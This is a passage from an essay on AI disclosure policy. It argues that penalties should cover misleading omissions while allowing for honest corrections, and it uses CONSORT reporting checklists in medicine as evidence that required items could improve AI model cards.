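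Penalties have to cover misleading omissions as well as false statements, because BAE deceived mainly by keeping quiet about unfinished work. They also have to allow for honest mistakes, as SB 53's good-faith exemption does. OpenAI and Anthropic have both corrected published system cards, and companies would be less willing to do so if every correction led to a fine.

### What checklists did for medical trials

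Despite the Nimrod's history, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended keeping them but making them shorter, writing them in-house with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody starts by assuming the aircraft is safe.

Medicine has better evidence on whether requiring specific items improves documents. CONSORT, first published in 1996, is a checklist of what a report of a randomised trial should contain. Many journals endorse it, and some make authors submit a completed copy. *The influence of CONSORT on the quality of reporting* combined 50 studies covering 16,222 trials. Reporting was better in journals that endorsed the checklist on 25 of 27 measures, and the difference was statistically significant on seven. The measures were the checklist's 22 items, four details about blinding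 and a total score (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012, *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*).

The largest improvement was in reporting allocation concealment, which means preventing the people who enrol patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. Papers in journals that endorsed CONSORT reported it 81% more often. Concealment matters because a doctor who knows the next treatment could steer healthier patients towards it and bias the result.

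The studies weren't randomised, and the review describes their validity as questionable. Journals that endorse CONSORT may attract more careful researchers. In a sample of 177 stroke trials, *Completeness of reporting of randomised controlled trials* found that average reporting scores rose from 4.9 in 1997–2000 to 6.8 in 2010–2016. Endorsement was still associated with better reporting after the researchers adjusted for date and the journal's prominence, so general progress is less likely to explain the whole difference. But *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported in published papers?* describes the improvements from endorsement as modest and reporting as still inadequate.

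All these studies measured what researchers reported, not how well they ran their trials. A report can describe an excellent method of concealment that the hospital staff ignored. Even so, readers can judge whether a method should have worked only if the report describes it.

STREAM's criteria for biology tests could improve model cards in the same way. If Osprey-2's developer had to state how many questions its test contained, more readers could tell whether 12% was a reliable result. A developer with only ten questions might be embarrassed enough to add more before publishing. That would improve the test as well as the card, but the CONSORT studies can't show how often this happens.
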